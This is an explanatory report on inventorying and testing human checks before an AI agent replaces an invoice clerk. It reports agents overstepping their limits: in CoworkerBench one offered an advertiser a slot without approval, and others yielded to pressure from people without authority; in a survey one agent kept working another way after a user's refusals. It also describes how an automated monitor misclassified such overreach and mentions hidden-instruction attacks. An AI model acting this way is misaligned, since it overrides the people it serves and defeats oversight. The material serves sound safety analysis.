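The company can estimate how many errors nobody noticed by planting known faults, called seeded errors, in the work. Many airports do this all day with software that adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the security officer whether they spotted the threat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that officers at one European airport found 88% of the added threats.

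A crime laboratory in Houston uses invented cases. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how it submitted 973 of them between 2015 and 2018, of which analysts recognised only 51 as tests. The invented company could adapt the laboratory's procedure:

1. **Choose someone outside the team to run it.** In Houston, a separate quality division prepares the cases and reports directly to senior management.
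2. **Study real cases and copy them.** The laboratory imitates the packaging, the paperwork and even the wording of police requests. A false invoice should arrive by the usual route, with a believable supplier and amount.
3. **Take the errors from the inventory.** The company could plant a bill a third above the supplier's usual one, or a request to change bank details in an oddly worded email. It should add a few invoices that look strange but are correct, to see how often the reviewer raises a false alarm.
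4. **Write down the right answer first.** Otherwise, it is tempting to decide afterwards that a vague query counted as a catch.
5. **Make sure the error can do no harm.** The company should block the planted payment at a later step and test the block beforehand. The laboratory searches its planted fingerprints only in a local database, so that they don't enter state and federal ones.
6. **Spread the errors out.** They should turn up at different hours and on different days, including busy ones.
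7. **Record the result and clean up.** The company tells the reviewer promptly and removes the false invoice from its accounts.

The second step is harder than it looks. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the airport's altered images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, they concluded that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Similarly, if all the false invoices have round totals, the company will measure how well its staff notice round totals instead of how well they catch false invoices.

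Planting errors can also improve detection by making errors more common. People miss more threats when threats are rare, which is one reason airports add false ones. A reviewer who scores well on a test with planted errors may therefore do worse after the company stops planting them.

Suppose the company had planted 20 errors among the large invoices before it launched the agent, and the team leader caught 12, or 60%. If they caught real errors at the same rate, the 18 refusals imply about 30 bad invoices, of which the company paid 12. It already knows about six of those. Because 20 errors is a small sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would mean between 22 and 50 bad invoices. The estimate also assumes the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones.

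### Whether it is fair to the staff

Planting errors deceives staff, so the company should tell them, and their union if they have one, that it will do this and why, but not when. Announcing each test would make the results much less useful. *Blind testing in firearms*, an article on another part of the Houston programme, cites evidence that analysts may behave differently when they know a case is a test. Even a general warning may make staff read more carefully, so they may catch more errors than they normally would.

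The company also has to decide how to use the results. Under European rules, many airports send officers who miss too many planted threats for retraining, and don't let them resume screening until they pass a test. That may be reasonable when a miss could bring down an aircraft. For an inventory, though, the company wants to know what the step caught, so it can leave names out of the results. A clerk who fears punishment might start refusing anything slightly unusual, which would raise the catch rate but delay many genuine payments.

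If a false invoice used in the test carries a real supplier's name, the clerk may ring that supplier and accuse them of fraud. The company should get the supplier's agreement first or invent a supplier with a telephone number that the test's organisers answer.

Some errors, such as a wrong dose on a patient's tray, are too dangerous to plant in live work. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff instead worked through a simulated case with eight planted errors and hazards. They found or avoided a median of six, but carried out a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check.

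A simulation may also be the only option if the agent has already replaced the team leader. The company could alter ten of 100 old invoices and ask the former team leader to review them all. The team leader will expect errors, so the test will probably overstate how many they used to catch. The company can still plant errors among the 360 invoices a year that the agent flags, since a person reviews those now.

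### The Claude Code study

Anthropic, an AI company, ran a test of this kind on people who approve the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks its user for permission before taking actions such as running commands. In auto mode, a separate AI model reviews these actions and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two modes.

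The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the automated check alone blocked 800 and people alone blocked six. Therefore, people and the automated check both blocked 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither blocked the remaining 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

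| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the people and the automated check would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the automated check caught alone, because the people blocked just six of the 116 commands it missed. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, you would expect the people to block about 16 of those 116. Apparently, the commands that were hard for the model were hard for people too, so a company can't calculate the benefit of adding a human reviewer just by multiplying the two error rates.

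The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The automated check's block rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The 13.6% may not apply to every human approval. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose. People would probably look harder if a command could delete a month of their work. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also sells the product and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

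The 89% figure is also limited because all the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check that missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In these misses, the check usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the automated check is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still let 11% through. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it has largely stopped attacks that hide instructions in what the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

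People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of these while allowing 94.1% of the necessary actions. They made only 18 decisions, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, whereas people in the Claude Code study had to find one bad command in a long series.

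The average also hides large differences between actions. In Yan's experiment, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of those who allowed the airport call may have wanted it. The invented company should record a separate catch rate for each kind of error, because a team leader who always notices an unknown supplier may never notice a small overcharge.

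A low catch rate may also result from what the screen leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that uninformative approval prompts, which show a command but not what it will do to the user's files, contributed to 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. A reviewer who sees only a supplier name, an amount and a green tick has the same difficulty. The company should repeat the test with the original documents on the screen before it decides that its reviewer is careless.

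### Where people use their judgement

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests to carry out single actions, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the whole approach before the work begins, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A single command may be one of dozens that afternoon, and its purpose may be unclear.

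The 39% suggests that people who rejected a plan had read it and formed an opinion, so a company that measures only the approval of single steps may miss most of the human judgement in a process. The figure doesn't mean that people caught 13 times as many dangers, because someone who rejects a plan may only prefer a different design.

Users also step in while the agent is working. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users of Claude Code let more sessions run without approving each step, yet interrupt about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. Refusing a step may have little effect. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee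 couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

The team leader at the invented company may have approved most invoices with little scrutiny but argued with the buyers every January about which suppliers to keep. A test with planted invoices would make the team leader look useless, and the company might then cancel the January meeting too. The company should ask the team leader when they last changed somebody's mind about a payment, and measure the check at that point in the process.

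### Why a high approval rate proves little

The team leader approved 1,182 of 1,200 invoices, or 98.5%. A perfect reviewer would have had the same approval rate if 18 invoices were bad. Similarly, most of Claude Code's requests were probably safe, so their 97% approval rate is by itself poor evidence that people click without reading, and the planted commands are much better evidence.

The company also has to consider how much each refusal was worth. Suppose 16 of the team leader's refusals saved €500 each and the other two saved €150,000 each:

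| | Number | Saved by each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small refusals | 16 | €500 | €8,000 |
| Large refusals | 2 | €150,000 | €300,000 |
| All refusals | 18 | | €308,000 |

Two invoices account for 97% of the value. At ten minutes each, the 1,200 approvals would have taken the team leader 200 hours and cost €10,000 at €50 an hour. The check saved far more than that this year. In a year without a large bad invoice, it would have saved €8,000 and appeared to lose €2,000.

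If large bad invoices arrive at random, twice a year on average, about one year in seven will have none, and a three-month period will have none about 60% of the time. So if the company removes the approval for a three-month trial and nothing goes wrong, it has learned very little.

Two cases are also too few to establish the average. The company may have had an unlucky year, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as one case every four years. Even then, the check would save about €45,500 a year, still well above its cost.

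The larger uncertainty is whether the company would have lost the money. If one of the €150,000 invoices was a duplicate and the supplier would have returned the payment within a week, the team leader saved €158,000 that year, not €308,000. The company should look closely at the two large cases and spend little time on the other 16. It should also keep those two cases for testing the agent.

### Formality or safeguard

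Some people would abolish routine approvals as an empty formality, and the Claude Code study and the research on nurses' double-checks are good evidence for their view. They can also argue that an empty approval may be worse than none, because the person who prepares a payment may take less care if two others will look at it.

Defenders of routine approval reply that a few refusals can justify all the other approvals, as in the team leader's case. They also argue that approvals deter fraud. An employee who knows that the team leader reads every large invoice may never try to submit a false one. The approval then prevents a loss without a refusal, an effect that planted errors can't measure.

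Deterrence is plausible, but the same argument can justify any check that never catches anything. The company can look for evidence of it. If it receives many more invoices just below €10,000 than just above, somebody may be avoiding the team leader's approval, which would show that people take the approval seriously and that they can get around it. The company can also watch whether unusual large bills become more common after the agent takes over. An approval may deter people even if the reviewer reads nothing, but only until somebody finds out.

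There is fairly strong evidence against asking people to approve dozens of small technical steps in a row. The evidence against asking them to approve a few large decisions they can understand is much weaker, and the value calculation is a good reason to keep doing so. The team leader's removed approval is therefore worth replacing, despite the 98.5% approval rate. To test the second signature on invoices below €500, the company could plant some errors and have a second person sign for a month. If that person catches almost nothing, the company can leave the signature out, since no single mistake there can cost more than €500.

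## Deciding what takes over each removed check

The team leader's approval is worth replacing, but not necessarily with another team leader. The agent may already make some of the judgements in the inventory, and a simple rule or a short delay could cover others.

### Whether the agent already makes the judgement

*CoworkerBench* (November 2026) gives a general idea of which judgements to doubt. Each of its 100 tasks puts an agent in an office job for one simulated workday, with other AI models as its colleagues. The researchers tested 11 models and graded them on 566 things that an agent must or must not do.

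On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which an agent could pass alone with the material it had. They passed 69.7% of the organisational checks, where the right action depended on other people, and only 61.3% of the organisational checks that required discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. In one task, an agent working for a television station had to move a show. The best agent rebuilt the schedule correctly, but in two of its three attempts it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed.

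These figures probably overstate how often agents fail at ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. But the benchmark was also easier in one way, because the agent could have learned every expectation from something in its simulated workplace. The invented company's agent has no way to learn what the warehouse supervisor said at coffee.

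Professionals also did some of the same workdays. The average agent beat them by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 on organisational checks other than discretion. On discretion and fairness it was ahead by one point, which could easily be chance. The professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed, so the comparison doesn't show that an agent would beat a clerk with years in the same job.

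Paying for a model to reason longer may not help much with its weakest area, holding back. When the researchers had nine models reason for longer, failures to do something necessary fell by 30%, but failures to hold back fell by only 10%. Many of the clerk's checks consisted of holding back.

The invented company can therefore expect its agent to do well at comparing documents, but should doubt it where the right response is to wait, refuse or ask someone. In some of the benchmark's failures, agents acted on a record without checking it, didn't ask the person who knew the answer, or gave in to pressure from someone without authority. Similar failures at the invented company would be trusting a signed delivery note, updating an account without ringing the supplier, and paying for the director's consultancy.

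### The replay test

The company can evaluate its own agent with a replay test, which gives the agent past cases whose right answers the company already knows. Suppose 60 of the clerk's 960 interventions last year stopped a wrong payment. The company runs those 60 invoices through a copy of the payment system, and the agent stops all 60 payments.

Catching all 60 bad invoices is a good result, but it doesn't prove that the agent never misses one. An agent that misses a share *p* of bad invoices has a (1 − *p*)^60 chance of catching 60 in a row. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. A higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 5%. After a perfect score, dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this bound.

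With 60 bad invoices a year and a 5% miss rate, the agent would let three through. That might be acceptable for small overcharges, but not if one of the three is for €150,000. To get the bound below 1%, the company would need 299 cases without a miss, which is about five years of the clerk's catches. If the agent missed one of the 60, the bound would rise to about 7.7%.

The company should mix in invoices that the clerk rightly paid, since an agent that stopped everything would also catch all 60. If the agent stops 30 out of 600 good invoices, it will stop roughly 600 good ones a year, more than the 360 invoices a person reviews now.

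The test should also run each case several times. The best agent in *CoworkerBench* solved 84% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 50% in all three. Running 60 cases three times is still less informative than running 180 different cases, because an invoice that is easy the first time will probably be easy the third time too.

### Why past cases can mislead

The 60 cases are ones the clerk caught. A kind of fraud that always got past the clerk won't be among them, so the company should add the overpayments it discovered later.

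The cases may also be too similar. If 56 of them were wrong prices and four were false bank details, the agent's perfect score is strong evidence that it catches wrong prices but very little evidence that it catches false bank details. With only four cases, the upper bound on the miss rate for bank details is 53%.

Giving the agent the same information that the clerk had is hard. If the file includes the clerk's note "held, one pallet short", the agent has the answer, but without the note it has no way to know about the pallet. The supplier file may also have changed since the clerk's decision. If it now has a warning about a thief, the agent can easily stop an invoice with that thief's account number. The company should restore each record to its state when the clerk decided, and list separately the cases that nobody could have solved from the records.

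If the company wrote the agent's instructions with these invoices in mind, the test doesn't show how the agent handles cases it wasn't prepared for. Whoever writes the instructions should not see some of the cases until the instructions are final. Even then, the result won't hold indefinitely, because thieves may write more convincing emails next year and a new model behind the agent may behave differently.

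### The choices for each entry

If the agent fails the test, or the company can't put together a fair one, there are six choices. The company can combine them.

A fixed rule suits a check that the company can express in data it already records. For example, software outside the agent can block any payment to a changed account until someone has rung the supplier on a number the company already had. The clerk held 312 invoices for new bank details last year, so at ten minutes each, the calls would take 52 hours a year. Neither a heavy workload nor a persuasive email affects the rule, whereas a language model that reads the same email as the agent could be misled in the same way. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies that build agents, recommends fixed logic for deciding which actions are risky. However, a rule catches only the cases its author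 thought of.

A second automated reviewer is better for checks that involve reading, such as noticing that an email doesn't sound like the bookkeeper, but it needs a specific question. In a side experiment for *CoworkerBench*, five models read whole workdays and judged only whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of them each objected to between 22% and 38% of the failed workdays. Several times they described the television agent's premature offer and approved of it. The benchmark's regular AI judge had a written description of each check and did better, though it still passed 29.5% of the checks that a human reviewer failed. The two results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest giving the second reviewer the inventory entry instead of asking whether the payment looks all right.

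Checking a sample afterwards works for errors that are common, small and easy to put right. Suppose someone reads one in 20 of the 11,640 invoices a year that nobody looks at now, which is 582. If 5% of invoices contain a small overcharge, the sample will turn up about 29, enough to estimate the total and ask for refunds. But if only 12 of the 11,640 are seriously wrong, the sample will miss all of them in more than half of years, and even when it catches one, the money will already have been paid.

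A company can set a delay or a spending limit without knowing in advance what might go wrong. The agent can go back to paying on Fridays, which does little harm if no invoice is overdue. The company can also tell the supplier's existing contact about any change of account, so that someone has a reason to object during the wait. A limit of €10,000 on the total paid to an account in its first month would cap the loss even if every other check failed, but it would also delay some genuine payments to new suppliers.

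The company can put a person back at the decision point, which takes more care than it seems to.

Finally, it can accept that the check has gone. This is reasonable when the check caught almost nothing, or when replacing it would cost more than the likely losses. A named manager should sign for the decision and record what the check was, how much the company expects to lose without it and when to review the decision. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a similar record for whole jobs. Their protocol requires a review every quarter if a company automates a job and every year if it keeps a person in the job. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander, which chose the protocol's scoring weights by internal consensus, and they have applied the protocol only to stylised jobs.

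Their automation warning is useful here even without the scoring. They calculate the share of a process's working time that the company has automated and issue a warning at 80%, because a series of individually sensible removals can leave nobody able to take over. They make an exception if regulations require a person somewhere in the process, which seems too generous, since that person may be approving things without reading them.

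### Putting a person back

A person is the natural choice to take over a check that depends on authority, such as refusing a director. Amazon reportedly did this by requiring senior engineers to sign off, though it denies having such a requirement. But a person who replaces the clerk won't automatically make the checks the clerk made.

The clerk learned what was normal by opening 12,000 invoices a year. A reviewer who sees only the 3% that the agent flags will see a bill from a typical monthly supplier about once every three years, so they can't learn that the bookkeeper signs with an initial or that the cleaning firm charges €14,000. In *CoworkerBench*, professionals working without an AI assistant met only 39.6% of the checks. This was partly because of the fast clock, but they were also newcomers who had to judge what was normal from a folder of documents.

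AWS also warns against showing reviewers only the proposed action. At the invented company, the screen should show the new email beside the supplier's last five, the bill beside the last twelve, and the phone number on file before the email arrived. The reviewer needs the power to hold a payment and enough time to use it. If they don't respond by the deadline, the payment should stay blocked. They should get few approval requests, since most people in the Claude Code study approved the dangerous command. They shouldn't be able to approve all future payments of one kind with a single click, because that removes the check again.

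Some information, such as the warehouse supervisor's remark about the missing pallet, won't appear on any screen, so it is simpler to let the supervisor hold the payment.

Even a well-informed reviewer may lose skills over time, as Mitchell and colleagues warned. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents do office tasks. About a fifth concerned people losing skills or the ability to oversee the agent, mostly in jobs where the agent assisted a person. These are a model's predictions, although workers found a sample of them plausible. As a small precaution, the reviewer could process a few dozen ordinary invoices from start to finish each month, which would also teach them about the suppliers.

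The invented company might end up with these decisions:

| Removed check | What takes over | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the supplier owns a new account | A fixed rule blocks the payment until someone has rung the old number | None of the documents shows who owns the account |
| Whether a large bill is normal | A fixed rule holds unusual bills, and a manager decides | The payment system has the earlier bills |
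| Whether an email sounds like the supplier | A second model compares it with earlier emails | The emails are still in the mailbox |
| Whether all the goods arrived | The warehouse supervisor can hold the payment | Only the supervisor knows |
| Time for suppliers to report their own mistakes | The agent pays on Fridays | The wait costs little |
| Whether to refuse a director | The finance manager decides | The agent might give in |
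| Small errors in price | Someone reads a sample every month | Suppliers usually refund them |

### How laboratories automated a human check

Hospital laboratories have already replaced a human check on a large scale. A technologist used to look at each blood result before a doctor saw it, to catch spoiled samples, faulty measurements and patient mix-ups. Many laboratories now release most results automatically and send the rest to a person.

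*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large Beijing hospital did this for thyroid tests. The system holds a result if the equipment reports a problem, such as a clot in the sample. It also applies three kinds of rule that resemble a technologist's checks.

The first kind is a limit. The system initially held any result outside the range that covered 99% of past patients. For TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, this range was 0.151 to 8.456 units.

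Another rule compares the result with the patient's last one, if that is no more than 60 days old. A big change may mean the blood came from someone else. The threshold for the change is 1.96 × √2 × √(*A*² + *B*²), where *A* is the variation in the measurement itself and *B* is the normal variation within one person. The formula includes √2 because both results vary. For TSH, *A* is 7.1% and *B* is 21.2%, so the threshold is about 62%. The system would release a result that rose from 2 to 3 units but hold one that rose from 2 to 3.5, although all these values are within the limits.

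The remaining rules flag results that don't make sense together. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from a Turkish laboratory. One part of a substance can't exceed the total. Very high potassium with low calcium suggests that an additive from the wrong kind of tube got into the sample.

The invented company could use all three. It might base the threshold for an unusual bill on each supplier's history, since "a third above the usual" is too loose for a firm that charges nearly the same every month and too strict for a builder whose bills vary widely. A consistency rule could add up a supplier's bills for the same job, which would catch the two €9,000 invoices.

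Gao and colleagues tested their system in stages. It first handled 503 simulated cases, releasing the 196 normal ones and holding the other 307. In a five-day trial with real patients, two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the results it released and would have held none of them. Over the next three months, the system released 43,224 of 57,488 specimens, or 75.2%. The researchers then loosened some limits that had made it hold good results, and the release rate rose to 77.8%. The median time to a result fell from 122 minutes before the changes to 89.

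Finding no errors in 151 cases puts an upper bound of about 2% on the error rate, by the same arithmetic as in the replay test. That rate would still allow around 850 wrong releases in the three months. The true number may be far lower, but a sample of 151 is too small to show it. Two of the ten authors also work for the company that supplied the equipment and software.

Rules that release more reports can also let through more of those an expert would reject. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, had experts from 20 Chinese hospitals judge 20,996 reports, of which they rejected 1,808. The old rules released 49.5% of all reports and 11.2% of the rejected ones. Looser rules based on past results released 73.9% of all reports and 24.5% of the rejected ones. Agreement with the experts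 still rose from 56.2% to 78.3%, because most reports were fine and the new rules held fewer of them. A company that looked only at overall agreement would think the check had improved and miss the increase in rejected reports being released.

The experts may not agree with each other either. Ünlü Gül and colleagues asked seven reviewers about 255 reports that the study's rules had released. One reviewer would have held six, and another would have held 45. If the clerk and the deputy differ this much, a replay test based on one person's decisions mainly measures how closely the agent's decisions match that person's.

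Running the rules alongside staff review can reveal faults that simulated cases miss. At the Turkish hospital in *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026), staff kept reviewing results for about six months while a column on their screen showed what the rules would have done. They noticed the rules passing some salt measurements that small disturbances, such as unstable voltage, had slightly altered, so the laboratory narrowed the limits. The software didn't receive patients' diagnoses, so people still had to review results that were abnormal in general but expected for a particular patient. The system released 71% of individual results, but only 21% of tubes had every result released, because a person has to review a tube if even one result is held. Çinpolat didn't measure how often the rules released something that a person would have held.

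Croatia's professional society for laboratory medicine has turned this kind of experience into a procedure. In *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (2025), Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues advise laboratories to test each rule with values just below, at and just above its limit, then compare the rule's decisions with a person's, paying most attention to results that the rules would release and the person would not. The laboratory manager approves the system before it goes live, and staff must be able to stop automatic release at any moment. The laboratory retests the system after any change, and at least once a year at first. The invented company could copy this procedure almost unchanged.

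The precedent is most encouraging for checks that people made from figures on a screen. Laboratory results are numbers from known machines, and fraudsters have little reason to forge a blood sample. A doctor who knows the patient also reads the result afterwards and can ask for another test. Even with years of data, the Beijing laboratory sends more than a fifth of its specimens to a person, whereas the invented company's agent flags 3% of invoices.

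### Where the law requires a person

European law requires human involvement in some decisions, however well the agent does in a replay test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions, such as refusing a loan, that a system makes about a person without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

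In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states left the change out. The wider proposal was still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026).

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The act classes many systems that companies use for hiring or credit decisions as high-risk. The requirement doesn't apply yet because a law postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*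 gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are safety components of regulated products.

Neither article is likely to cover most of the invented company's payments. Its suppliers are mostly companies, and paying invoices isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 22 might matter if the agent refused to pay a self-employed window repairer who depended on the money. If the company later used an agent to screen job applicants, it would have to consider both laws. When a law requires a person at some step, the inventory entry should name the law, so that nobody later removes that person to save time.

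## Judging whether the inventory is complete and keeping it current

The invented company now has several lists of checks from its interviews, event logs and hazard analysis. Some items describe the same check in different words, so the company has to merge the lists before it can estimate how many checks it is still missing.

### Merging the lists

The company can treat two findings as one check if they concern the same decision point, the person was looking for the same problem, and one replacement would cover both. The clerk's calls to suppliers who changed banks, the decision tree's rule about new bank details, and the hazard analysis's question about who owned a new account probably all point to the same check. Noticing an oddly worded email is a separate check, because a rule that requires a phone call about new bank details wouldn't catch a strange email asking for early payment.

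The merged entry should list every source that revealed the check and note whether each did so independently of the others. For example, the clerk explained the hold on invoice 4417 only after the interviewer showed them the log, so the interview wasn't an independent source for that check.

Sources sometimes conflict. Suppose the clerk says they rang about every change of bank details, but the payment system records hardly any calls during the 312 holds. The company checks its telephone bills, with the clerk's agreement, and finds a call to the supplier during 250 of the holds. For the other 62, the clerk may have used a mobile phone, settled the matter by email or not checked at all. The entry should therefore say that the clerk rang in at least 250 of 312 cases.

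A log is usually better evidence of when and how often something happened, while a person is better at explaining what they saw. If the log shows a hold that the clerk doesn't remember, the deputy may have been using the clerk's account. If the clerk describes a check that isn't in the log, the company should first find out whether the system had anywhere to record it. If the company can't settle a conflict, it should keep both versions and mark the entry as unresolved.

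### Estimating how many checks are missing

Suppose the interviews found 18 checks, the logs and hazard analysis together found 15, and 10 are on both lists. The company knows of 18 + 15 − 10 = 23 checks. It can estimate the total by capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If the second batch contains half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

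At the invented company, the checks from the interviews are the marked fish. The second list contains 10 of those 18, or 56%. If it also contains 56% of all the checks, then its 15 checks are 56% of the total, *N*:

10 / 18 = 15 / *N*, so *N* = 18 × 15 / 10 = 27

To estimate the total number of checks, multiply the lengths of the two lists and divide by the number of items that appear on both. By this estimate, about four checks are missing here.

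That number is very rough. If the company wrongly matched two pairs of checks, the real overlap is eight, the number of known checks is 25, and the estimated total rises to about 34, so about nine are missing. Chance also affects the estimate, which is why Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer a range to a single number. With the original matches, one common method gives a range of about 24 to 37 checks in total.

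The formula depends on four assumptions:

1. The set of checks is the same during both searches.
2. The company has matched the duplicates correctly.
3. Finding a check by one method doesn't change the chance of finding it by the other.
4. Each method is equally likely to find any of the checks.

The invented company broke the third assumption when it used the log to choose cases for the interviews and asked the clerk questions from the hazard analysis. Both steps increase the overlap between the methods' findings, which makes the estimate too low. The company can reduce this problem by counting only what each method found without help from the others.

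The fourth assumption is also false, because some checks are easy to find and others are hard, whatever the method. Suppose there are 40 checks, 20 easy and 20 hard, and each list contains 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each list then has 18 checks, with about 13 on both. The company would know of 23 checks and estimate a total of 25.

Checks that no method can find don't affect the estimate. Suppose that besides the 27 checks, there are 13 that leave no event in the log, that the clerk can't describe, and that guard against a harm nobody thought of. The lists would still have 18 and 15 items with 10 in common, so the company would still calculate 27 when the true number was 40.

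The estimate can be too high if the two methods tend to find different kinds of check, because the overlap is then unusually small. The company cannot know whether this error would cancel out the others.

Since 1992, software researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected the same document. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations recommend a model that allows some faults to be harder to find than others. With two lists, the simplest version of that model adds half the number of items that are on only one list to the total found. The invented company has 13 such items, so the estimate is 23 + 6.5, or about 30.

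Better models don't make up for having too few inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested the models on real inspections and found that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and that the underestimates were substantial. The company has two lists, so it should treat the 27 as a reason to keep looking. It could get four lists by separating the log findings from the hazard analysis and having a second interviewer talk to the deputy and the buyer without seeing the first interviewer's notes.

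The organization can also test the inventory on cases that nobody used to build it, such as 50 of the clerk's other interventions, by checking whether an entry explains each one. If the entries explain all 50, they probably cover at least 94% of the interventions in the log. However, most of those interventions will involve common checks, so the test can miss rare ones, and it can't reveal a check that never left a trace.

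### What process safety requires

Companies that run chemical plants and oil platforms have long had to ask what a departing employee did beyond their job description. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published guidance on this, *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, in 2003, and its website still lists it as core guidance for major hazard sites. The main technique is mapping, in which the company lists what everyone affected by a reorganisation does, including paperwork, communication and occasional duties such as helping in an emergency. It then looks for tasks that nobody will have in the new organisation, and adds up the working time to see whether anyone will have too much to do. The company also tests the new arrangements against realistic emergencies.

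HSE warns that most sites have important knowledge, relationships and activities that nobody has recorded, and that a company will lose them unless it discusses them with the people involved. It advises companies to start measuring before the change, for comparison, and to review the effects again six months to a year afterwards. It also advises them to be ready to reverse the change if the risk proves significant.

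The guidance isn't compulsory, but some sites have stricter legal duties. British nuclear licences require operators to control any change to their organisation or resources that may affect safety. Operators must also keep a register of the people involved in managing the hazard and what each one does, which is similar to the inventory the invented company is making.

Companies may not realise when a change needs this treatment. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* (2020) gives the example of managers who treat a move as a relocation of facilities when it also separates technicians from their team. The effects can take years to appear, as when a company cuts its specialist engineers and notices nothing until an unusual problem comes up two years later. By then, managers who wanted immediate proof of harm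 will have dismissed the objections to the cuts.

### The Longford explosion

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. Much of the state of Victoria had no gas for about two weeks. The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* describes the accident and quotes at length from the Royal Commission's report on it. Pumps that circulated hot oil had stopped, and a steel vessel that normally ran at about 100°C cooled to about −48°C and became brittle. Hours later, workers restarted a pump and hot oil flowed into the vessel. The vessel cracked and released gas, which caught fire.

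Engineers used to work at the plant every day. Their job was partly to monitor whether it was running within safe limits, but they also talked to the operators. The Commission considered such informal exchanges "often the means of transfer of vital information". In the early 1990s, Esso moved the engineers to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away, without assessing the risks. They could still visit or take phone calls, but most of the monitoring passed to operators and supervisors, who concentrated on immediate production rather than long-term trends.

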